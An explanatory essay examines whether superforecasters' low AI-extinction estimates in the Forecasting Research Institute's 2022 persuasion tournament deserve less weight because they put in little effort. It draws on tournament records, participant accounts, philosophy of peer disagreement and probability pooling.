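# Did superforecasters put in too little effort for their AI-risk estimates to count?

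## The 2022 tournament and the dispute over effort

Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Since 2022, several projects have asked superforecasters for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) destroys humanity, and their estimates have been far lower than those of AI-risk specialists. Some critics discount the low estimates because the superforecasters spent little time on AI and barely engaged with the arguments for worry. Others reply that long engagement with those arguments mostly attracts believers and hardens their views, without making them more accurate. Much of the dispute concerns the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022.

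### How a superforecaster earns the title

The label "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 to 2015, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*. Their team won a forecasting contest set by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that the project recruited thousands of online volunteers, picked the top 2% each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams for the following year. The XPT accepted people who held the label from that period. It also took top performers from later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc., as Williams explains in a post written with FRI.

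In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, said that superforecasters earned the title by giving very accurate answers, over a year or two, to questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether a certain country would see protests. He added that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

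Scores distinguish much less between forecasts of extinction by 2100 than between forecasts on the Good Judgment Project's questions. The project used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who puts 70% on a yes-or-no event that then occurs scores 0.18, while someone who puts 40% on it scores 0.72. Over many questions, differences of that size separate good forecasters from poor ones. Extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, in which case a forecaster who gave extinction 0.38% will score about 0.00003 and one who gave it 3% about 0.0018.

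The training also bears on effort. AI Impacts lists grit among the habits of superforecasters, but Tetlock's first rule for aspiring superforecasters is to triage, which means not wasting time on "cloudlike" questions, where even elaborate models cannot beat chance. A superforecaster who put extinction by 2100 in that class would have had a defensible reason to spend little time on it, but that reason would not make the resulting estimate any better informed.

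### The design of the XPT

The tournament had 169 participants, but FRI's own posts differ on how many were superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's count is more likely to be right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

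The domain experts were recruited for their specialist knowledge of a risk such as AI, regardless of their forecasting record. They came through advertising, professional networks and approaches to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Karger calls them a convenience sample of people willing to join a four-month project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full tournament report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do good, and many of its members treat AI risk as a priority. Karger notes that the superforecasters who joined may also be more concerned about the risks than superforecasters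 in general, because three told him that they would not take part as they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

Participants worked through four stages on an online platform. They first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups argued and revised again. In the fourth, participants looked at other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

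The tournament had 59 questions, according to Clancy (2023) in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Everyone had to answer the questions on existential risk, which covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The complaint about effort starts from the fact that AI was one subject among several for nearly everybody.

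FRI paid cash for persuasion to the forecasters whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. It also set money aside and promised bonuses for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2024 or 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe. That method fails for 2100, since few people will work harder today for a small payment at the end of the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already noted that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

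FRI therefore asked each person for three numbers on the long-run risks: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what domain experts would say. It rewarded only the accuracy of the two predictions, which it calls intersubjective accuracy. Karger defends the method with an experiment on 1,500 members of the public, who answered short-run questions in three groups of 500. The group paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as the group paid for being right, and both beat the group with no incentive. Whether this result carries over to questions about 2100 is unknown. The XPT's headline figures, including superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk, are the participants' own beliefs, which FRI did not reward for accuracy.

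### The figures for AI

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the world population falling below 5,000. The table gives group medians for events by 2100, from forecasts made in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT.

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, first stage | 0.5% | 6% |
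| AI causes extinction, final stage | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe, final stage | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction, final stage | 0.07% | 0.5% |

At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved since the first stage, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, despite months of contact with worried experts. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing. News during those months or the departure of some experts may have caused part of it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side "materially moved" the other's views, and FRI adds in its announcement that this held even among the most active participants.

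The superforecasters and the experts gave virtually identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. They were also closer on the pace of AI than on its danger. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They also disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So the groups agreed where a historical frequency could guide them and disagreed where the answer depends on a chain of argument. Knowing the argument should matter most on the second kind of question, but a mistaken conviction can also last longest there because no early result exposes it.

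Small changes in how a question is asked can shift estimates by more than all of these differences. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of AI extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When it showed the same people the odds of some rare events before asking, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such forecasts highly misleading. If they carry no information, it doesn't matter which group tried harder.

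### Two claims about the gap

Critics who raise the effort objection argue that superforecasters' AI-risk estimates deserve less weight because the forecasters engaged too little with the question. In the strongest version, they grant that superforecasters are skilled but argue that this skill consists largely of finding a good base rate and adjusting it, and that AI extinction has no base rate. On this view, forecasters have to assess the arguments about how such systems might behave and whether people could control them. Those who have not worked through these arguments can rely only on a general sense that dramatic predictions fail.

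Some XPT participants hold this view, and complained that others were closed-minded and engaged too little. A commenter under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* agrees, and compared the XPT with Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and higher estimates of AI risk. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and had deeper technical expertise. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support, since it found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. However, it surveyed AI specialists, not superforecasters, and people may just as easily have learned the concepts because they were already worried.

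According to the conviction reply, long engagement with AI-risk arguments raises belief and confidence more than accuracy. On this view, the people who spend years on the subject are mostly those who found the arguments appealing from the start, and they become surer the longer they work with like-minded colleagues. If the superforecasters had put in ten times the hours, those who stayed might have become more worried without becoming more accurate.

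Supporters of the conviction reply usually argue either about who enters the field or about what happens to them afterwards. A commenter under FRI's announcement made the first argument, pointing out that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is a much odder choice for a working researcher than for a superforecaster, so the experts who signed up were probably unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The nearest thing to an authoritative statement of the second comes from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely the further off any embarrassing result would be. They report that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. These findings fit the conviction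 reply, but they would also fit a group that sincerely expects the danger to arrive late, and they do not show that hours of study produced the pattern.

The reply often comes with a blunter argument. In the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one contributor reasoned that domain experts have a poor record at prediction and superforecasters a much better one, so everyone should revise their view of AI risk accordingly. Another answered that many excellent forecasters, including Samotsvety, give much higher figures. The XPT's scores cannot settle this yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups were similarly accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve, and that there was no link between accuracy and views on long-run risk.

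The two claims can both be true. The superforecasters may have done too little work, while the experts' work may have mainly confirmed the views that drew them to the subject. In that case, neither the 0.38% nor the 3% estimate deserves much trust.

### Hours, exposure and understanding

People on both sides use "engagement" to mean the hours someone spends, their exposure to the arguments, or their understanding of them, and these can differ greatly. For example, a patient deciding whether to have a knee operation may spend twenty evenings reading accounts by people who were pleased with their surgery and see almost none of the case against it. Or she may hear the surgeon's case for operating and a physiotherapist's case for waiting in a single half-hour appointment. She understands the surgeon's case if she can explain to a friend why the joint will get worse without an operation and what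 scan result would change the surgeon's mind, even if she then declines the operation.

The XPT did not ensure all three. FRI set no minimum number of hours for discussion. Merging the teams gave each group access to the other's arguments, but what people encountered varied. Karger recalls experts who justified a forecast by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and superforecasters who replied that this was one man's opinion. In such an exchange, a superforecaster learned the experts' number but not their reasons for it. The closest thing to a test of understanding was the task of predicting the other group's median, which a person can guess correctly without knowing the reasoning behind it.

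Karger replies to critics that the XPT drew more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that anyone can say of any study that the participants should have spent longer. This is a fair reply to a complaint about hours, since critics could make that complaint however many hours participants spent. It is a weaker reply to a critic who says that many superforecasters could not have explained why the experts were worried. That critic wants participants to show that they understood the experts' concerns, which might take an afternoon.

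## When low effort justifies discounting a forecast

Even if superforecasters barely engaged with AI risk, it does not follow that their estimate is too low, or that it deserves little weight. A critic needs further premises to reach either conclusion. Written out in full, the effort objection runs as follows:

1. The superforecasters engaged little with the question.
2. More engagement would have changed their estimates.
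3. The change would have been upward.
4. The domain experts do not share the fault.

The objection fails if the superforecasters engaged a good deal. The critic must also use "engaged" to mean the same thing in every premise, whether hours, exposure or understanding.

If more engagement would not have changed the estimates, the lack of effort did no harm. A doctor who recognises shingles at a glance does not become more reliable by looking at the rash for another hour. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that disagreements often persist after people have received and discussed all the easily communicated facts. This is a general remark, not a measurement, but it fits the XPT, where months of argument barely moved the superforecasters' median.

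If more engagement would have changed the superforecasters' estimates, but as often down as up, readers should trust the figure less without thinking it too low. Discounting an estimate means giving it less weight when combining it with others, while correcting it means moving it in a known direction. A bathroom scale with erratic readings should be discounted, but one that always reads two kilos light can be corrected and then trusted as much as any other. A critic who wants only a discount doesn't need to claim that more engagement would have raised the estimates. The discount will raise the combined figure anyway, because it shifts weight to the experts, who gave a higher number.

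How much weight the superforecasters' estimates deserve depends on how they compare with the experts'. If the experts' own reading was one-sided, the extra time they spent is no reason to favour their estimates.

### Judging effort apart from the answer

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) considers when a person may give less weight to someone who disagrees with her. It defends the equal weight view, on which a person who disagrees with an epistemic peer should be no more than 50% confident that she is the one who is right. She counts someone as a peer on a claim if she thinks that, should they disagree about it, they are equally likely to be mistaken.

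Elga then allows for the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose someone knows that her friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and beforehand would have given an 80% chance that he would be the one mistaken if they disagreed on a hot day. When they do disagree on a hot day, she should be 80% confident that he is wrong. In a dispute over a multiplication, the circumstances Elga counts as relevant include how much scratch paper each person had and how much coffee each had drunk. Low effort is another relevant circumstance. If someone thought, before seeing any forecasts, that people who spend two hours on a question usually do worse than people who spend two hundred, they can apply that view to the XPT.

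But she must form the view without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A critic cannot point to the 0.38% and conclude that anyone who gives such a number has not thought hard. Elga supports this condition with an example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could be 70% sure of being right each time they disagreed, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge, even though she had only compared her friend's answers with her own. A specialist makes the same mistake if she treats each low estimate of AI risk as further proof that superforecasters are careless.

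Elga gives some weight to a strong sense that the other answer is absurd. If two friends split a modest dinner bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably trust her own figure. But this advantage can disappear if each finds the other's answer absurd. Both sides of the AI dispute have this reaction, as three superforecasters made clear when they declined to join the XPT.

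The question of AI extinction is also hard to separate from other disputed questions. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann does not count Beth as a peer on abortion because she thinks Beth is wrong about related matters, such as whether humans have souls. If Ann set all these matters aside, she might have no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. Similarly, a specialist may think that superforecasters are wrong about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how much it will speed up growth and whether people could control it. That specialist will then rate them poorly on extinction however long they worked. The parallel holds only partly, because the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate on short-run questions, which gives readers some neutral ground for comparing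 them.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. He argues that the right response depends on the original evidence as well as the disagreement, and that splitting the difference can make an unreasonable belief count as reasonable merely because someone holds it. On his view, a reader who has worked through the case for AI risk and assessed it correctly may rely on that assessment, although enough independent dissenters can outweigh it. A reader who has not done that work must judge the forecasters without assessing their arguments, and their effort is one of the few things such a reader can observe.

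In an earlier work that Elga quotes, Kelly defined peers as people equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Critics who raise the effort objection say superforecasters don't know the arguments well enough, while supporters of the conviction reply say the experts are too biased.

### Noise and shared blind spots

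Carelessness distorts one person's forecast much more than it distorts the median of about 80 forecasts, which is what the XPT reports. If people make their mistakes independently, those who guess too high largely balance those who guess too low. Bostrom and colleagues relate this to Condorcet's jury theorem. As they describe it, a group's average estimate tends towards the truth as the group grows, provided its members are more likely than not to guess correctly and their errors are uncorrelated.

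Suppose that each of 80 forecasters makes an independent error that typically multiplies or divides the true odds by ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median will typically be off by a factor of only about 1.4. The XPT medians for AI extinction differ by a factor of eight, so independent careless errors of this size could hardly explain the gap.

If a quarter of the variance in those errors comes from something all 80 forecasters share, the median will typically be off by a factor of about 3.3. Recruiting 80,000 forecasters instead of 80 would reduce that only to 3.2, because a larger group doesn't cancel a shared error. Only a shared error in a known direction can justify correcting the median upward.

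Superforecasters who were short of time may have independently relied on the same rule of thumb, such as that dramatic predictions usually fail. Low effort could plausibly lead to a shared error in this way. But the rule causes an error only if it misleads in the case of AI, and a critic would have to show that with arguments about AI, not with the number of hours forecasters spent.

Whether people's reading gives them a shared error depends on how they choose what to read. In *Unpossessed evidence*, Milburn quotes the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's definition of a fair sample of evidence as one chosen by a process that gives every possible sample of that size an equal chance. A superforecaster who picked five papers at random from the whole literature for and against AI extinction would have a small but fair sample. Eighty people who each did this would give scattered answers with an informative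 median. If all 80 instead read the same five columns mocking the idea, their median would be biased downward. The median of experts who read only what worried colleagues recommended would be biased upward.

A critic can accept this without blaming the superforecasters. Some philosophers hold that evidence a person lacks can make their belief unjustified, and cite thought experiments that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Goldberg replies in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman would have rejected this use of them, because he thought such evidence could undermine knowledge but not justification. On that view, a superforecaster may have been reasonable in giving 0.38%, and people who know more may still be right not to rely on it.

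Anyone who wants to correct the figure needs to know what the forecasters were missing. Elga imagines someone who has secretly seeded the clouds and is sure that a trusted weather forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. That person should believe roughly what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. For AI, a critic would need to identify a particular argument or experimental result that the superforecasters had not seen, and be able to estimate how it would have changed their forecasts. Pointing out that they left a large literature unread is not enough, because it doesn't show which way the literature would have moved them.

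### How much hangs on the discount

A worked example shows how far a discount can move the final answer. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is about as large a step as moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If the experts get a share *w* of the weight, the combined figure is:

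combined log-odds = *w* × experts' log-odds + (1 − *w*) × superforecasters' log-odds

With equal weights, this means multiplying 32 by 262 and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 92, or 1.1%. The table repeats the calculation with less weight on the lower figure. It also repeats it for a pair of estimates much further apart, from a debate FRI organised in 2023 between people worried about AI and skeptics.

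| Weight on the lower figure | 3% and 0.38% | 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| A quarter | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| None | 3% | 20% |

If a reader fully accepts the effort objection and ignores the superforecasters, the combined estimate from the XPT medians less than triples, from roughly 1% to roughly 3%. Ignoring the lower figure in the second pair multiplies the combined estimate by about twelve, from about 1.7% to about 20%. The increase is larger in the second pair because a change in weight shifts the combined log-odds in proportion to the gap between the groups.

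The quarter-weight row already implies a large difference in quality. If two groups make independent errors and neither is known to lean high or low, the standard method weights each group by the inverse of its error variance. Giving superforecasters a quarter of the total weight implies that their typical error is about 1.7 times the experts', and giving them 1% implies that it is about ten times as large. Nobody has measured these errors for extinction forecasts, but a tenfold difference would be surprising in two groups with similar short-run accuracy.

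Correcting a forecast can produce the same number as discounting it, but for a different reason. Someone who thinks a shared blind spot made the superforecasters' odds three times too low would triple them, then give both groups equal weight, and again arrive at about 1.8%. If the experts' figure is also unreliable, the correction still stands, whereas discounting the superforecasters only moves weight onto another poor estimate.

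The method works better on two group medians than it would on the individual forecasts behind them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some XPT participants, most of them superforecasters, put extinction risks at exactly zero. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so one such answer would make the whole group's average zero, while in a median it counts as just one more low answer.

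Some forecasters would average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know which to trust. Averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. For 20% and 0.12%, the plain average is about 10% instead of 1.7%, so the choice of formula matters more than cutting the lower figure to a quarter of the weight. The plain average makes sense if one group is right, the other is mistaken, and the reader cannot tell which, while averaging log-odds makes more sense if each group has part of the evidence. Under plain averaging, discarding the lower figure can at most double the result, so the effort objection matters much less.

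### Learning that a forecaster can foresee

A superforecaster might concede that reading more would make her more worried, but give 0.38% because she has not done the reading. If she means that the reading would raise her estimate on average, and she trusts how she would respond to it, her position is inconsistent and she should raise her estimate now.

The principle behind this is conservation of expected evidence. As Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains, the estimate a person holds now must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence, counting each in proportion to its probability. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E* that may or may not turn up:

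P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The equation holds because *H* can be true either with *E* or without it, and the two terms on the right are the probabilities of those two cases. Suppose the superforecaster thinks that after a month of reading, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up at 2% and a three-in-four chance of ending up at 0.2%. The weighted average is 0.65%, so that is the estimate she should give today.

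Under this principle, a forecaster's current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be alarmingly capable. That person would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their current estimate should be 42%. They have an 80% chance of moving up eight points and a 20% chance of moving down 32. A superforecaster can therefore expect, without contradiction, that reading more would probably raise her estimate a little, provided that she also sees a smaller chance of a large fall.

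Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a one-in-ten chance that their own estimate will later grow tenfold, or more than a one-in-two chance that it will double. Going from 0.38% to the experts' 3% is roughly an eightfold increase, so a superforecaster at 0.38% must be at least 87% sure that careful study would not bring her to the experts' figure. If she is less sure than that, her estimate is too low by her own standards. Carlsmith found a similar inconsistency in his own forecasts. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 while giving a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. This implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once they existed, but he expected to be much more frightened.

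All of this assumes that the person trusts her later judgment. Carlsmith gives the exception of a passenger with a flying phobia, who knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board. She should not adopt that estimate while still on the ground. Supporters of the conviction reply can appeal to this exception. A superforecaster may predict that after months among worried people her estimate would rise simply because she kept their company and heard their arguments repeatedly, and she may therefore refuse to raise it now. She also cannot simply treat the views of long-time readers as a forecast of her own if the people who kept reading were mostly those the arguments had already persuaded.

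The principle also applies only to a person's own expectations. Someone who has read the literature may know that it contains a strong argument, while a superforecaster who has not read it can only guess whether it does. The superforecaster's estimate can therefore be consistent but too low.

### A charge that fits every answer

Any group can accuse the people who disagree with it of not thinking hard enough. An astrologer can say this to an astronomer, who has probably never cast a horoscope. Superforecasters can say it to AI specialists who have never checked how often past predictions of disaster failed. If the accusation were enough to dismiss a dissenter, every group could use it to keep its own view.

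If a rise in the superforecasters' estimates after careful study would support the effort objection, then by conservation of expected evidence, the absence of a rise must count against it. Critics may break this rule by blaming a low estimate after little reading on the lack of reading, and a low estimate after long reading on a failure to understand. Yudkowsky illustrates this error with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt and dismissed a good life because witches pretend to be virtuous.

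To make the charge of low effort testable, a critic has to define sufficient engagement in advance, without referring to the forecaster's final number. The standard might be forty hours with a reading list that both sides accept as fair, followed by a written account of the case for worry that a worried specialist accepts as an accurate statement of their view. The experts would have to meet the same standard with the case against worry. The critic would also have to predict a result, for example that the superforecasters' median would rise above 1%.

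Suppose a reader initially gives the effort objection a 50% chance of being right. She thinks the median has a 70% chance of exceeding 1% if the objection is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Her confidence in the objection should then rise to about 88% if the median exceeds 1% and fall to 25% if it does not. A critic who would not lower his confidence at all if the median did not exceed 1% was not treating the study as a test of the objection.

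Even then, a rise would show only that the reading changed people's minds, which could happen because the arguments are sound or merely persuasive. The study would also need a comparison group that spent the forty hours on something else, since alarming AI news during those weeks could raise everyone's estimates. It should assign people to the two groups at random, because superforecasters who volunteer for forty hours of reading about AI extinction may already be more open to the idea than others.

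## What tournament records and participants say about effort

FRI kept records of who finished the XPT, what they forecast and what they wrote. About a dozen participants have also publicly described how the work went. But the XPT set no standard of engagement, so nobody can count how many forecasters met one.

### Who stayed to the end

The experts dropped out far more often than the superforecasters. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the rates at 51% and 19%. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the tournament paper's two versions written by the AI model Claude, quotes a footnote from the version published in 2025 that can be used to check those rates. According to the footnote, 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, these numbers give the commenter's rates. They also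 confirm Williams's head count, since the reverse split would give dropout rates of 56% for experts and 10% for superforecasters.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 89 | 80 |
| Completed all four stages | 72 | 39 |
| Dropped out | 19% | 51% |
| Had spent over 200 hours on existential-risk causes in the previous year | 11% | 44% |

The dropout rates are evidence against the simplest form of the effort objection, that superforecasters were less willing than experts to do the work. Four in five superforecasters finished the four-month project, while half the experts dropped out. But people can stay in a tournament without studying AI, and the experts had done more of their work before it began. The last row of the table, from FRI's full report, is the closest the records come to a count of hours. Participants reported those hours themselves, and they cover work on every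 existential risk, not only AI.

Dropout can also distort the medians if those who leave hold different views from those who stay. One participant who dropped out, and who claimed no expertise, had put a lot of thought into the first round but lost interest when nobody on their team, themselves included, started a discussion. They also found it tedious to reword the same general doubt about existential risk for some 60 questions. If doubters like this left the expert group more often than worried people did, the remaining experts would be more worried, on average, than the original group.

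If answering FRI's survey after the tournament is a sign of effort, the only available numbers link more effort to lower estimates. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The median for the 21 AI experts who answered had been 2%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This evidence is weak, because leaving out 11 superforecasters can move the median by only about six places in the ranking, so the drop mostly shows that few forecasts were close to the middle. Worried participants may also have left because they felt that nobody was listening.

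The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of FRI's working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the summary of these evaluations questioned whether FRI had adequately considered bias from dropout and whether its choice of experts was reasonable, and criticised the confidence intervals for not properly capturing the uncertainty. The published paper discusses dropout less than the working paper did and includes no formal analysis of the bias.

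Only 32 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The others were 15 generalists on long-run risks, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The 3% median for AI extinction therefore comes from at most 32 people, and a few departures could shift it more easily than they could shift the superforecasters' figure.

### How participants divided their time

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than many of his teammates, recalled that the organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He thought this spread participants' efforts to persuade each other over too many questions. He would have preferred to ignore most of the 59 questions and argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

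A participant who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found an old note showing that one of their initial forecasts, on a pandemic question, had taken about 90 minutes. At that pace, a first forecast on AI extinction would also take about 90 minutes, and first forecasts on 15 questions would take more than 22 hours. The typical participant probably spent less time, because this one thought they had spent longer than others on writing clear notes.

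Participants wrote five million words, an average of about 30,000 each, but the work was very uneven. One participant said only about a third of their team joined the discussion at all.

According to another participant, FRI required activity on the forum while superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, but not after it merged the teams. The merged stage matters most for the effort objection because it was the superforecasters' main chance to hear the experts' reasons. By then, people had been participating for months and their motivation was already fading.

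Superforecasters also had fewer experts left to talk to. FRI's account of the AI discussions draws on summaries from nine teams. If those were all the merged teams, the 39 experts who finished would average about four per team, perhaps two of them AI experts. A superforecaster could have read every comment on their team's page and still have seen the case for worry from only one or two AI experts.

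FRI found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This is the best evidence in the records against the objection that superforecasters put in too little effort. If they gave low estimates because they had not engaged, those who engaged most should have changed their estimates the most. But FRI did not say in its announcement how much of the participants' activity concerned AI, and someone could rank among the most active by writing mainly about nuclear war.

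People who argue a lot in public may also find it harder to back down. *Deep Analysis* quotes a passage of the published paper in which Karger and his co-authors compare the XPT with the Delphi method, where people forecast anonymously, see a controlled summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. They concede that not requiring anonymity throughout may have been a mistake, since people change their minds more easily in private and when they have not publicly committed themselves. If they are right, even many more hours of the same kind of argument might have changed little.

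Some participants, however, wanted more personal contact. The one who had spent 90 minutes on a forecast felt no connection with teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and thought that teams of three to five would have held their interest better. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics, and kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. These complaints don't contradict the paper, because anonymity may make it easier to concede a point but less appealing to take part.

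### What the teams wrote about AI

FRI asked each team to summarise the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. The summaries show that the teams had encountered the case for worrying about AI. They include arguments that people may get only a few attempts at aligning an advanced system (making it pursue the goals its makers intend), that companies and governments will hand over control because AI is more efficient, and that humans would struggle to keep control if progress were very fast. They also describe ways AI could kill huge numbers of people, such as through engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and nuclear war.

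The arguments on the other side were often logistical. Several teams doubted that AI could bring the population below the tournament's threshold of 5,000. They pointed to island populations, desert peoples and uncontacted tribes, and one team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt them down than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Other teams doubted that existing methods would lead to general intelligence, or noted that AI enthusiasts had been wrong about dates before.

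This is good evidence that forecasters saw the arguments, at least if they read their team's summary. It is weaker evidence that they understood them, because a team can list an argument that only one member could explain.

The documentation for the AI question gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates. One reader of the full report noted that four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The Unjournal's summary raised the possibility that participants anchored on the earlier forecasts they saw. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had borrowed the structure of Joe Carlsmith's published estimate and filled in their own numbers. A hurried participant who relied on the list would have answered about 5%. The experts' first and final medians were fairly close to that and the superforecasters' were far below it, so copying would explain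 the experts' figures better than the superforecasters'. A hurried superforecaster could still have ignored the list and relied on a rule of thumb.

Consistency between a forecaster's answers is another possible sign of care. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. The overall risk cannot be lower than the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk if it arrives:

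P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070)

In the survey, the superforecasters' median estimates of AI risk were 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI, which together allow at most about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070. Yet their median date for an advanced AI system in the tournament was 2060, which suggests about a 50% chance by then. The experts' answers do not fit together much better. Their median risk estimates of 2% overall and 6% given AGI allow at most a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2070, although their median date was 2046. The tournament and the survey defined advanced AI differently, and medians of separate answers can conflict even if each person's answers are consistent. Still, the mismatch gives no reason to think that only the superforecasters were careless.

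### Accounts of low effort

Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI risk, later said that superforecasters arrived at lower numbers than his "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". An XPT participant replied that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged in depth and that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own subgroup. The participant thought much less effort had gone into the estimates than people would assume from what journalists and effective altruists had written about them.

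McCluskey wrote that the first round of persuasion was "moderately productive", but that discussion stopped yielding much after a couple of weeks and then dragged on for nearly three months. He recalled that many superforecasters thought people were overhyping AI again, as they had before earlier letdowns, and that he never got them to examine the matter closely enough to see why he disagreed.

McCluskey was not much more impressed by the experts. He saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't already know, and he suspected that most changes of mind during the tournament were "the blind leading the blind". This makes it hard to cite him in support of discounting only the superforecasters, because that argument requires that the experts do not share the fault.

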